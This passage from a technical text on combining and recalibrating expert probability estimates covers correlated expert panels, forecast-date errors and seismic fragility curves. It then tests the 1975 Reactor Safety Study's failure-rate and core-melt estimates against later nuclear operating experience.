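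Kahn's model also combines experts. If N experts are interchangeable and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, each one's log-odds gets a weight of κ/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). Kahn's example has two experts who state 70% and 80%, a prior of 50% and a κ of 0.9. If the experts are independent, the combined probability is 88%, higher than either estimate because each adds evidence. With a correlation of 0.95, the formula gives 74%. (Kahn reports 76%, which corresponds to a κ of 1.)

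Kahn tested the model on ten simulated experts and on two medical data sets, one on diabetes and one on liver disorders, treating each measurement on a patient as an expert's opinion. None of the tests used human experts. On the simulated data, Kahn's model and logistic regression did equally well and had the best scores. A rule that assumed independence matched them when the experts were independent, but got much worse as the correlation and the number of experts increased. No method was consistently best on the medical data.

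### Correcting forecasts before averaging them

Turner, Steyvers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, used forecasts from a website where 1,401 volunteers gave probabilities for 176 questions about whether an event would happen by a given date, such as whether Greece would default on its debt in July 2011. They fitted the log-odds correction by Bayesian methods to 90% of the questions, predicted the other 10%, and repeated this until they had predicted every question.

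| Method | Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Average the stated probabilities | about 0.15 | |
| Average, then correct the average | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Correct each forecast, then average the probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
| Correct each forecast, then average the log-odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| Correct each forecaster separately, then average the probabilities | 0.141 | 8% |
| Correct each forecaster separately, then average the log-odds | 0.110 | 28.2% |

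After the individual forecasts were corrected, averaging their log-odds worked better than averaging their probabilities. Fitting a separate correction for each forecaster, with partial pooling between them, added little. It gave the best average score but did worse than the common correction on 131 of the 176 questions. It also counts the same outcome as a new observation for each forecaster, so it overstates how much can be learned about 1,401 people from 176 outcomes.

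In the version with a common correction and averaged log-odds, α was −0.70 and β was 1.16, so a stated 20% becomes 9% and a stated 50% becomes 33%. The volunteers had overestimated the probability of change, and most of the events they were asked about did not happen. The value of α partly reflects how the organizers chose the questions. Applying the same correction to a risk model would lower nearly every probability, and the analyst would need some reason to think the model's events resemble those on the website.

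A slope fitted to a crowd's forecasts may not suit a single expert. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, review studies in which averaged forecasts usually needed a slope above 1, which moves them away from 50%. Experts' averages needed less of this correction than those of other groups. Averages may need this correction because people who feel they lack information stay close to 50%, even when the group as a whole knows enough to be more confident.

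### Forecast dates

A forecast date has an arbitrary zero, but the waiting time from the day of the forecast does not. If an expert predicted in 2015 that something would happen in 2030 and it happened in 2020, he forecast a wait of 15 years and the actual wait was five. The error ratio is 3. Errors in waiting times usually grow with the length of the wait, since a three-year error is large for a forecast about next year and small for one about the middle of the century. The lognormal model is therefore a natural choice:

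ln(forecast wait / actual wait) = b + ε

Here is an invented record for one expert at the end of 2025.

| Forecast made at the end of | Forecast wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Error ratio | ln E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 2014 | 6 | 5 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| 2016 | 12 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.10 |
| 2019 | 5 | more than 6 | below 0.83 | below −0.18 |
| 2020 | 15 | more than 5 | below 3.0 | below 1.10 |

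The last two rows are censored and enter the likelihood in the same way as the batteries that were still in service. We set σ to 0.9 and give b a standard normal prior. From the three finished waits alone, the estimate of b would be 0.58, and the analyst would multiply the expert's next forecast by 0.56. With all five rows, the most probable b is 0.24 and the multiplier is 0.79. Most of the difference comes from the 2019 forecast, the only one in which the expert is known to have expected the event too early. A new forecast of 10 years becomes a median of 7.9 years, with a 90% interval from about 1.6 to 40 years.

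The sign of the bias is easy to get wrong. An expert who underestimates the speed of progress overestimates the wait, so b is positive and the correction shortens the wait. His probability that the event happens by a given date is too low, so α is also positive. Reversing the sign of b in the example would turn the 10-year forecast into 12.7 years instead of 7.9. As with component lifetimes, entering each wait as a rate avoids the confusion.

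The corrected forecast also has to change as time passes. If four years go by without the event, the analyst removes the part of the distribution below four years and rescales the rest. The median moves from 7.9 to 10.7 years after the forecast, so the median remaining wait is 6.7 years, not the 3.9 years given by subtracting four from the original median.

A lognormal waiting time implies that the event will happen eventually. If it may never happen, the analyst needs a separate probability q that it ever does. The probability that it happens within T years is q·F(T), where F is the distribution of the wait given that the event happens. The probability that it has not happened after T years is 1 − q·F(T), so a long wait can mean either that the expert's dates are too early or that q is too high. The analyst may not be able to tell which from the record alone.

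When an expert gives probabilities for several dates instead of one date, the analyst can apply the log-odds correction to each probability. With an α of 1.1 and a β of 1, an expert's 10% within five years, 50% within 15 and 90% within 40 become 25%, 75% and 96%. The event's actual date settles all three forecasts, so they count as a single outcome in the record.

Han and Budescu developed a one-parameter correction for such cumulative probabilities and applied it to the European Central Bank's survey of economic forecasters. Their formula leaves a probability of 1/C unchanged, where C is the number of ranges the forecaster chooses between. In one example with nine ranges for inflation, a slope of 0.62 improved the forecaster's Brier score from 0.112 to 0.062, but Han and Budescu chose that slope using the outcome. The correction also moved the forecaster's median from the fifth range to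 the sixth, where inflation turned out to be, so the improvement did not come only from the change in spread. For dates, the ordinary log-odds line is easier to interpret because, with α at zero, the median date stays the same and β changes only the spread around it.

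## Combining experts who share the same errors

The precision-weighted average of several experts' estimates assumes that their errors are independent. Engineers who have read the same test reports will often make the same mistake about a valve, and the average counts that mistake once for each engineer. To prevent this, the analyst has to include the correlations between the experts' errors in the likelihood.

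### The error model for a panel

Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, developed a normal model for this purpose and found that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence. For failure rates, let y be the column of the n experts' log estimates, b the column of their biases, and h a column of n ones. Then

y = h·ln u + b + ε, where ε is normal with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ.

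The diagonal entries of Σ are the experts' variances σᵢ². The entry for experts i and j is ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ, where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between their errors. With a lognormal prior, the posterior is again lognormal, with

1/s² = 1/σ₀² + hᵀΣ⁻¹h

ln m = s²[ln m₀/σ₀² + hᵀΣ⁻¹(y − b)]

If every correlation is zero, these are the formulas for independent experts.

Without a prior, the posterior median is a weighted geometric mean of the bias-corrected estimates. *A Statistical Model for Combining Biased Expert Opinions* (Martz and Bryson, 1984) derives an estimator of this form by maximum likelihood. Martz had earlier objected to treating the Reactor Safety Study's estimate as data, but his model with Bryson treats experts' estimates in much the same way.

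### How many independent experts a panel is worth

If all n experts have the same dispersion σ and every pair has the same correlation ρ, they all get equal weight. The variance of the sum of their errors has n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean log error:

Var = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

If n experts' errors each have variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For independent experts it would be σ²/n, so the panel is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. At a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so no panel with that correlation is equivalent to more than two independent experts.

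| Experts | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| unlimited | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

In the relief valve example, the prior median is 1 × 10⁻³. Ten experts, each with a median error ratio of 0.5 and a dispersion of 0.9, give estimates with a geometric mean of 1 × 10⁻⁴.

| Panel | Posterior median | 90% interval |
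|---|---|---|
| One expert who states 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Ten experts, ρ = 0.5 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Ten experts, ρ = 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would cut the upper end of the interval by more than half.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed in general that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and derived bounds on its precision. The value of each further source can fall very quickly, and they found that even an unlimited number can be worth considerably less to a decision maker than knowing the truth. If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, the second expert adds the equivalent of a third of an independent expert, and the tenth adds less than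 a fiftieth. An eleventh whose errors were unrelated to the others' would count as a full independent expert. An analyst with money for one more interview should therefore look for somebody who works from different evidence.

*How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) explains the result with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the scatter of the data and allows for correlation. In the panel model, hᵀΣ⁻¹h is the square of the distance that the panel's expected estimates move when ln u rises by one, measured relative to the experts' typical errors. If the experts usually err together, a shift in all their estimates is hard to distinguish from a shared error, so adding another expert of the same kind helps very little.

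### Shared evidence and measured correlations

Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, propose combining the experts' evidence instead of their opinions. In their example, one person has seen 30 heads in 100 coin tosses and another has seen 3 heads in 10. If they watched different tosses, together they have seen 33 heads in 110. If they watched some of the same tosses, they have to subtract the duplicates, which requires knowing which tosses they both saw.

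When two experts base their estimates on equal numbers of tests and share half of those tests, their errors have a correlation of 0.5. An analyst who sees only the two estimates has the equivalent of 1.33 independent experts. Pooling the tests themselves would raise this to 1.5, because averaging the estimates counts each shared test twice. An analyst can therefore benefit from asking experts for their sources as well as their estimates.

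If the analyst cannot trace the evidence, a record of outcomes can show how strongly the experts' errors are correlated. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, looked at 28 panels from the TU Delft studies. For each seed question, they noted whether each expert's median was above or below the true value, then calculated the correlations between experts. In a panel of eight experts on how radioactive material spreads after a nuclear accident, the correlation was positive for every pair and averaged 0.55. All eight medians were too low on eight of the 23 questions. If each expert had been too low just as often, but independently of the others, the expected number of such questions would have been less than one.

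Counting only whether experts were too high or too low understates how strongly their errors are correlated. If the log errors are normal and each expert is too high half the time, a correlation of 0.55 between the directions implies a correlation of about 0.76 between the log errors themselves. The eight experts would then provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones.

Kallen and Cooke tested 26 panels and rejected independence in only 12, which they thought was weaker evidence of dependence than many would have expected. But they noticed that these panels tended to have more seed questions. They rejected independence in 12 of the 14 panels with at least 14 seed questions and in none of the 12 with fewer. Most likely, the panels with fewer questions had too little data to reveal dependence. Most mathematical methods for combining experts still assume independence, as Wilson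 (2017) points out in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*.

### What a record of outcomes can remove

Experts can share both a constant bias and errors that vary from question to question. Suppose a panel has estimated the failure rates of four valves that plants later tested. The panel's average log errors were −1.5, −0.2, −1.1 and 0, and the experts' estimates were close together each time. The overall average is −0.7, so the analyst multiplies the panel's next estimate by two. This removes the constant bias, but the same correction would have left errors of −0.8, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.7 on the four valves. The analyst can estimate from the record how large such errors usually are, but cannot predict the direction of the next one.

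The table applies this to ten experts with a dispersion of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.5. The prior for the panel's bias is a standard normal, and the analyst has no other information about the new valve.

| Earlier valves with known outcomes | Standard deviation of the panel's bias | Standard deviation of ln u | 90% interval, factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 3.3 |
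| 20 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 3.1 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.67 | 3.0 |

As with a single expert, the first five outcomes provide most of the benefit. Even with an unlimited panel and an unlimited record, the interval would extend a factor of 2.8 in either direction.

Before any outcomes are known, an unknown shared bias has the same effect as correlated errors. If the shared bias has a standard deviation of 1 and the experts' other errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.9, any two experts' total errors have a correlation of 1/(1 + 0.81), or 0.55. The analyst can account for this by adding the variance of the shared bias to every entry of the error covariance matrix Σ. That variance shrinks as more outcomes become known, but the correlation ρ between case-by-case errors remains. The analyst should subtract the estimated bias before calculating ρ to avoid counting the bias twice.

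### Negative weights

When experts differ in dispersion, the formula can give one of them a negative weight. For two unbiased experts and no prior, the weight on the second is

w₂ = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The second expert's weight is negative if ρ is greater than σ₁/σ₂. With dispersions of 0.6 and 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8, the second expert gets a weight of −0.24 and the first gets 1.24. If the first expert states 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the second states 1 × 10⁻⁴, the combined estimate is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is higher than either.

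This odd result occurs because the second expert tends to make the same errors as the first, but larger. When his estimate is the lower of the two, both are probably too low, so the analyst uses the gap between them to correct the first expert's estimate. This reduces the standard deviation only from 0.60 with the first expert alone to 0.59 with both.

The risk is much larger than the gain if the analyst has to estimate the correlation. When a dozen outcomes give an estimate of 0.8, the 90% interval for ρ runs from about 0.50 to 0.93, so the weight on the second expert could be anywhere from 0.14 to −0.86. An analyst who used −0.86 when the true correlation was 0.8 would report a standard deviation of 0.49, but the actual one would be 0.68, which is worse than ignoring the second expert.

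Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, conclude that negative weights arise when forecasts are highly correlated and have similar variances, and that the estimated weights are then very uncertain. With dispersions of 0.85 and 0.90, for example, the correlation has to exceed 0.94 for a weight to be negative, and a small error in either dispersion can change which expert gets that weight. The usual practice is to set negative weights to zero, which Radchenko and colleagues consider reasonable but not optimal.

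The problem affects positive weights too. According to *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, averages that try to account for accuracy and dependence tend to perform poorly in practice, and unstable weights are an important cause. In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for why estimated "optimal" weights perform poorly.

One compromise is to move the estimated weights partway toward equality. With a short record, it seems better still to give all the experts the same σ and ρ. They then get equal weights, and the correlation affects only the width of the posterior, which is much less sensitive than the weights to mistakes about ρ. For ten experts, changing ρ from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the standard deviation of the mean log error only from 0.61 to 0.72.

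### Seismic fragility curves

A seismic fragility curve gives the probability that a piece of equipment fails at each level of earthquake stress. Few plants have been through a severe earthquake, so analysts ask experts for percentiles of the curve, such as the ground acceleration at which half the pumps of a certain type would fail. *The Assessment of Probability Distributions from Expert Opinions* (Mosleh and Apostolakis, 1986) applies a Bayesian method to these curves. Its likelihood includes the random error in each estimate, systematic bias, dependence between experts, and dependence between percentiles from the same expert. Mosleh and Apostolakis also varied the model's parameters to see which affected the results.

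Positive correlation between the errors in one expert's answers makes the position of a failure curve more uncertain and its steepness less uncertain. For example, an expert might state the accelerations at which 5% and 95% of the pumps would fail, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the error in each log estimate. If he overestimates the strength of the pumps, both figures will probably be too high. If the correlation between the two errors is 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.47 for the midpoint of the curve and 0.32 for the log distance between the percentiles. Assuming independence would give 0.35 and 0.71, so the analyst would be too confident about where the curve lies and not confident enough about how steep it is.

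### Copulas

The covariance model describes each expert's error with a normal distribution on the log scale. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions of any shape into a joint distribution, so the analyst can choose the dependence separately from the shapes. In the version that Kallen and Cooke tested, which Jouini and Clemen proposed in 1996, the likelihood is

L(u) = c[1 − G₁(u), …, 1 − Gₙ(u)] · g₁(u) ··· gₙ(u)

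where gᵢ is the density that expert i states, Gᵢ is its cumulative distribution and c is the density of the copula. For independent experts c equals 1, and the formula simply multiplies the densities, as in Morris's rule. Kallen and Cooke used Frank's copula, which has a single parameter and gives every pair of experts the same dependence. They set it from the average correlation between the experts.

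The copula combination performed poorly. For the eight nuclear experts, its calibration score was 0.0001, compared with 0.15 for an equal-weight average of their distributions. In the Dutch real estate study, it scored 0.02, compared with 0.33 for the best manager. Kallen and Cooke expected a multivariate normal copula, which allows a different correlation for each pair of experts, to do better.

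Even with a better copula, an analyst should first correct each expert's distribution for bias and overconfidence, which Kallen and Cooke did not do. Multiplying densities produces a narrow result, and if one expert gives a value zero probability, its combined probability is also zero. An equal-weight average keeps the full range of the experts' opinions, which helps when each expert's interval is too narrow.

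### Grouping experts by their reasons

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed after the Second World War, collects opinions in rounds. In the probabilistic version, each expert privately gives percentiles and a written rationale, reads the others' anonymized answers, and then revises their own. After two or three rounds, the organizers usually average the final distributions with equal weights. Because the experts have seen one another's figures, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

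*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (Wilson, Farrow and colleagues, 2023) replaces the equal-weight average with a Bayesian model that groups experts by their rationales. Experts' answers vary around the center of their group, and the groups' centers vary around an overall center. Answers from two experts with the same rationale are therefore more correlated than answers from two with different rationales, and a large group cannot dominate merely by its size. Adding experts never reduces the variance to zero. The method needs no seed questions, but without them it cannot detect a bias shared by all the groups.

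Wilson and colleagues had no data from an actual Delphi exercise, so they tested the model for quantities on an earlier study of erosion inside embankment dams, which had 11 experts and 11 seed questions. The rationales were not available, so they grouped the experts by profession (seven consultants, two utility engineers and two academics). The score is the average log of a distribution's probability density at the true value, and higher is better.

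| Source of the distributions | Average log score |
|---|---|
| Worst expert | −8.14 |
| Best expert | −2.78 |
| Equal-weight average | −1.70 |
| Bayesian model | −0.68 |

The model assigned the true values about 2.8 times the probability density that the equal-weight average did. All the experts were overconfident, and the model's much wider intervals probably explain most of its advantage over them. Wilson and colleagues do not report a version of the model without groups for this study, so it is unclear how much the grouping helped.

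They also ran the model without groups on 45 TU Delft studies. The probability that it had a higher average score than equal weights was 0.999. The probability that it beat Cooke's performance-based weights was only 0.66, but his method had the benefit of the seed questions.

The model for events works the same way with probabilities. Wilson and colleagues illustrate it with ten synthetic expert probabilities, based on a real elicitation, that a pump in a water pumping station will fail during a flood. Eight experts who shared one rationale gave probabilities between 33% and 49%, averaging 41%, and two who shared another gave 9% and 11%. Weighting all ten experts equally gives 35%, while the model gives 30%. Weighting the two groups equally would give 26%. The model's answer is probably higher than that because its prior is centered on 50%.

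The model's 30% is a compromise that none of the ten experts gave, so the analyst should also read their rationales. Something near 10% would be a better answer if the two low estimates came from experts who knew that the pump stands above the likely flood level, but 41% would be better if those experts had forgotten that the pump's power supply could flood.

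## Nuclear risk estimates compared with later operating experience

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 is one of the few large risk models old enough to check against later experience. Its analysts estimated failure rates for pumps, valves and diesel generators and combined them into a frequency of core melt. By the early 2010s the world's reactors had run for more than 10,000 reactor-years. The study's estimated failure rates for diesel generators were several times higher than the rates at later plants, but its estimated core-melt frequency was probably too low.

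### How the study set its ranges

The NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) describes how the analysts estimated a failure rate for every component in their fault trees, which trace a system failure back to the component failures that could cause it. They collected figures from the Defense Department, NASA, industry and nuclear plants, plotted the figures for each component, and chose a range that covered about 90% of the points. People with experience in reliability work and plant operation decided how much weight to give each point. The analysts then rounded each end of the range to the nearest half power of ten, so that it began with a 1 or a 3, and fitted a lognormal distribution with the two ends as its 5th and 95th percentiles.

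Most of the ranges spanned a factor of 10 to 100, which corresponds to error factors between 3.2 and 10. Rounding alone could move either end of a range by a factor of 1.8. The analysts accepted this because they wanted to estimate the final risk only to within about a factor of ten. They meant each range to describe both how a failure rate varied across a fleet of 100 reactors and their own uncertainty about that rate.

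A range that covers 90% of the published figures does not necessarily have a 90% chance of covering the true rate. If several handbooks had copied the same wrong number, the figures would cluster around it and the range would be narrow.

The analysts compared their ranges with a year of experience from the 17 US reactors that operated throughout 1972. Utilities reported about 700 failures and anomalies, and the analysts kept the 303 that involved safety equipment and fitted their categories. To get a failure probability per demand, they divided the number of failures by the number of plants, the average number of components per plant and the average number of tests per component. The results did not contradict the ranges, but this is weak support because the analysts had already based the ranges mainly on plant experience wherever they had it.

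### Diesel generators in 1972 and later

When a nuclear plant loses its outside power supply, emergency diesel generators have to start and then keep running. *Bayesian Inference in Risk Assessment* (Kelly and Smith, 2009), a course for NRC staff, gives later industry averages for failures to start and failures to keep running, taken from *Historical perspective on failure rates for US commercial reactor components* (Eide, 2003). The means of the 1975 ranges and the error ratios follow from the lognormal formulas.

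| | Fails to start, per demand | Fails to run, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 range (90%) | 1 × 10⁻² to 1 × 10⁻¹ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻² |
| 1975 mean | 4.0 × 10⁻² | 8.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Later industry mean | 5.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Later 90% interval | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.5 × 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.2 × 10⁻³ |
| E, comparing means | 8 | 7 |
| E, comparing medians | 9 | 3.4 |
| Later mean inside the 1975 range? | no, below it | yes |

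The 1975 figures look far too pessimistic. If the later distribution describes the plants correctly, only about one in seven plants has a starting-failure probability within the 1975 range.

The list of incidents from 1972, which has 22 entries for diesel generators, suggests a different explanation. If each of the 17 plants had two diesels and tested them monthly, there were 408 starts that year, and counting every entry as a failure to start gives a rate of 5.4%. But many entries record other problems, such as spurious trips, a torn coolant hose or unsteady output. Eight entries plainly describe a failure to start, and one of those covers two failures, so the total is nine, or 2.2%. Both rates fall within the 1975 range, and the study's rounding would have turned either of them into 3 × 10⁻².

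The 1975 estimate matched the failure rate of diesels at the time fairly well. By the strict count, that rate later fell by a factor of about four. Eide found that many other components also had lower failure rates than in the 1970s and 1980s.

Failures to run are harder to compare. The 1975 range was for diesels carrying emergency loads, and its upper end was 30 times the highest figure in the industrial sources, which ranged from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻³ per hour. The later figure is a composite of two rates. Some of the sevenfold gap may therefore exist because the two groups of analysts defined a failure to run differently. Comparing the means also exaggerates the gap, because the 1975 lognormal was so wide.

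An analyst could extend the table to other equipment using the averages in *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events at U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (Eide, Wierman and colleagues, 2007).

### Repair times

Engineers also had to estimate how long repairs would keep equipment out of service. In 1987 Mosleh and colleagues compared such estimates from nuclear probabilistic risk assessments with plants' maintenance histories. *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (Winkler, Hora and Baca, 1992) reports that the estimated mean was within a factor of four of the actual mean in 11 of 12 cases. If the estimates were unbiased, that would fit a dispersion of about 0.8.

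Nine of the 12 judged means were too high. An unbiased group would overestimate at least nine about 7% of the time by chance, so the evidence of pessimism is modest. In an earlier study of generators, engineers erred in the opposite direction and considerably underestimated repair times. A correction based on the 12 judged means would have made the generator estimates worse.

The experts' one systematic error in the 1987 comparison was to underestimate how much the average repair time varied from one plant or component to another. An analyst who corrected only the experts' mean estimates would still be too confident about any particular plant.

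### Broadening the ranges

Several later plant studies reused the 1975 ranges, but their analysts suspected that the experts who gave them had been overconfident. The analysts therefore treated the ends of each range as the 20th and 80th percentiles instead of the 5th and 95th. On the log scale, this leaves the median unchanged and multiplies the standard deviation by 1.645/0.842, or about 1.95.

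Martz (1984), in *On Broadening Failure Rate Distributions in PRA Uncertainty Analyses*, objected that such broadening was generally much too conservative. In one comparison, the broadened distribution was more than two powers of ten wider than the one he could justify. In another, he could justify raising the probability beyond each end of the range from 5% to at most 12%, instead of 20%.

Applying his 12% and the usual 20% to the starting failures of diesels shows how much the choice matters.

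| Probability beyond each end of the 1975 range | New 90% interval | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (as published) | 1.0 × 10⁻² to 1.0 × 10⁻¹ | 4.0 × 10⁻² |
| 12% | 6.3 × 10⁻³ to 1.6 × 10⁻¹ | 5.1 × 10⁻² |
| 20% | 3.3 × 10⁻³ to 3.0 × 10⁻¹ | 8.1 × 10⁻² |

Only the broadest interval contains the later industry average of 5.0 × 10⁻³. But broadening the interval also doubles the mean, which was already eight times the later average. A probabilistic risk assessment that uses the mean would therefore be further from later experience with the broadened interval than with the original one.

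Martz instead proposed an empirical Bayes model, which estimates the width of the distribution from the data rather than fixing it by a rule. The model separates real differences between experts from noise within each expert's estimate. Suppose, as an invented example, that the log estimates for a valve have a variance of 1.0, of which noise accounts for 0.6. The distribution of differences between experts then has a variance of only 0.4. The resulting distributions are narrower, and the analyst can explain their width. They may still be centered on the wrong value, though, if the experts share a bias.

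Apostolakis (1985) took up the dispute in *The Broadening of Failure Rate Distributions in Risk Analysis: How Good Are the Experts?*, and Martz (1985) responded in the same issue. The experts' calibration can be measured by counting how many true values fall outside their 90% ranges. An analyst who assigns a 20% probability to values beyond each end of a range expects 40% of true values to fall outside, and one who assigns 12% expects 24%.

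Winkler and colleagues describe several groups of technical experts whose intervals Cooke compared with known values. Ten space engineers estimated the reliability of space systems, and 35 of the 80 true values fell outside their 90% intervals. For 11 experts on how material disperses in the atmosphere, 37% of 396 true values fell outside. Three of four experts on how the material settles on the ground were well calibrated. Most of these results are closer to 20% than to 12%, and Shlyakhter's widening model also gives a stretch factor of about 1.95 for physical measurements. The usual rule therefore seems reasonable for a single expert's interval.

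The 1975 ranges came from many sources and partly described real differences between plants, so we cannot judge whether they are too narrow from an expert's overconfidence about one number. Martz was right to want the width estimated for each component.

### Whether reactors without a core melt could test the study

The study's median estimate of core melt frequency was 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, with a 95th percentile of 3 × 10⁻⁴. If a fleet runs for T reactor-years without a melt, the usual 95% upper bound on a constant melt rate is 3.0/T, and the 50% bound is 0.69/T. The 310 melt-free US reactor-years in Apostolakis and Mosleh's 1979 paper give a 95% bound of about 1 × 10⁻², which is 32 times the study's 95th percentile. Lowering the 95% bound to the study's 95th percentile would take 10,000 melt-free reactor-years, and lowering the 50% bound to its median would take about 14,000.

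The Lewis Committee, a review panel, had said that WASH-1400 greatly understated its error bounds. Lellouche (1981) tried to answer this criticism for the Electric Power Research Institute in *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction*. He started with the experience of US reactors, added reactors worldwide and then the US Navy's, and projected how this experience would grow. He concluded that the study's median could not be too low by more than a factor of four.

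Parry (1981), in *Comments on "WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction"*, made two objections to Lellouche's analysis. First, Lellouche assumed that every plant has the same melt frequency, whereas the distribution in WASH-1400 partly describes differences between plants. Second, Lellouche extended the melt-free record to 2000, but this shows only that such a record would be consistent with the WASH-1400 estimate, not that the estimate is valid.

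In his reply to Parry, Lellouche conceded that the plants were probably not identical but doubted that they differed as much as Parry thought. He still considered the study's total core-melt frequency quite conservative. In another letter of the same date, he noted that if the 95% bound were the true rate, melts would occur along the way and keep the bound from falling as fast as he had projected. Allowing for them raised his factor at the 95% level from about 4 to about 9. He added that about 16 melts would have to occur for that estimate to be true.

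Parry's argument was stronger, because the projection depended on the assumption that no reactor would melt before 2000, and the dispute was about how often reactors melt.

### What the later accidents add

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The three accidents are Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011), and counting Fukushima's three damaged cores separately gives five. The table compares these counts with the Reactor Safety Study's mean of 9 × 10⁻⁵.

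| Events counted | Reactor-years | Observed rate per reactor-year | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 accidents | 15,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |
| 3 accidents | 10,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.30 |
| 5 damaged cores | 15,000 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.27 |
| 5 damaged cores | 10,000 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.18 |

All four error ratios are below 1, so the study seems to have been too optimistic by a factor of two to six. The lowest observed rate is close to the mean of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ that Apostolakis and Mosleh reached in 1979, before most of this operating experience.

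Three accidents is a small sample. At a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, which the 2012 paper uses as a conservative figure for light-water reactors, we would expect 1 to 1.5 accidents, and the chance of three or more would be between 8% and 19%. With three accidents in 12,500 reactor-years, the 90% interval for the rate runs from 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.2 × 10⁻⁴, which includes the study's mean but not its median. Five core-damage events would be stronger evidence if they were independent, but one tsunami caused three of them.

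The choice of reactors matters as much as the choice of events. The study covered American light-water reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design that used graphite. Excluding it leaves two accidents. Counting only US power reactors leaves Three Mile Island, which does not meet Lewis's "core on the floor" definition. Under that definition, the observed US rate is zero and E is undefined.

Researchers who count accidents have generally judged these estimates more harshly. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that statistical studies have almost universally found that probabilistic safety analysis, another name for PRA, dramatically underestimates the risk of accidents. Its database contains more than three times as many accidents as those of studies that relied only on the official international severity scale. The 2012 paper also uses a broad set of 99 events from 1952 to 2009,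 including fires, steam generator leaks and corroded pump shafts. Larger counts reduce sampling error, but most of these events never came near a core melt, so an analyst cannot divide a predicted frequency of core melt by an observed frequency of leaks and fires.

### How pessimistic components can add up to an optimistic total

The same study overestimated how often diesels fail, by later standards, and probably underestimated how often cores melt. Both can be true if the model understated the ways several failures can happen together.

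The analysts classed about a tenth of the 1972 failures as common mode, meaning one cause could affect several components. In one case, all four water-level sensors at a reactor were out of adjustment, and the same person had calibrated them all. Suppose a plant has two diesels that each fail to start with probability 5 × 10⁻³. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. If a tenth of each diesel's failures come from causes that disable both, the probability is 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 21 times as high. Knowing each diesel's failure rate exactly would not reveal the error of assuming independence. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency diesels at once.

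The study included common-mode failures in its calculations, but possibly not enough of them. A European exercise from the 1980s suggests that failure estimates depend heavily on the structure of the model. Eight teams estimated how often the same backup water system at a French reactor would fail, and Winkler and colleagues report the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest.

| What the teams shared | Highest estimate divided by lowest |
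|---|---|
| Nothing at first | 25 |
| A comparison of their qualitative analyses | 36 |
| The same fault tree | 9 |
| The same fault tree and the same data | about 1 |

Agreeing on a fault tree cut the disagreement by a factor of four, and agreeing on the data removed the rest. Nobody knew the true failure rate, so the exercise measured agreement rather than accuracy. It still suggests that correcting every component estimate in a model without changing its structure removes only part of the error. A record of past totals, such as core-melt frequencies, reflects errors in both the component estimates and the structure, but it has far fewer entries.

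### Pipe breaks

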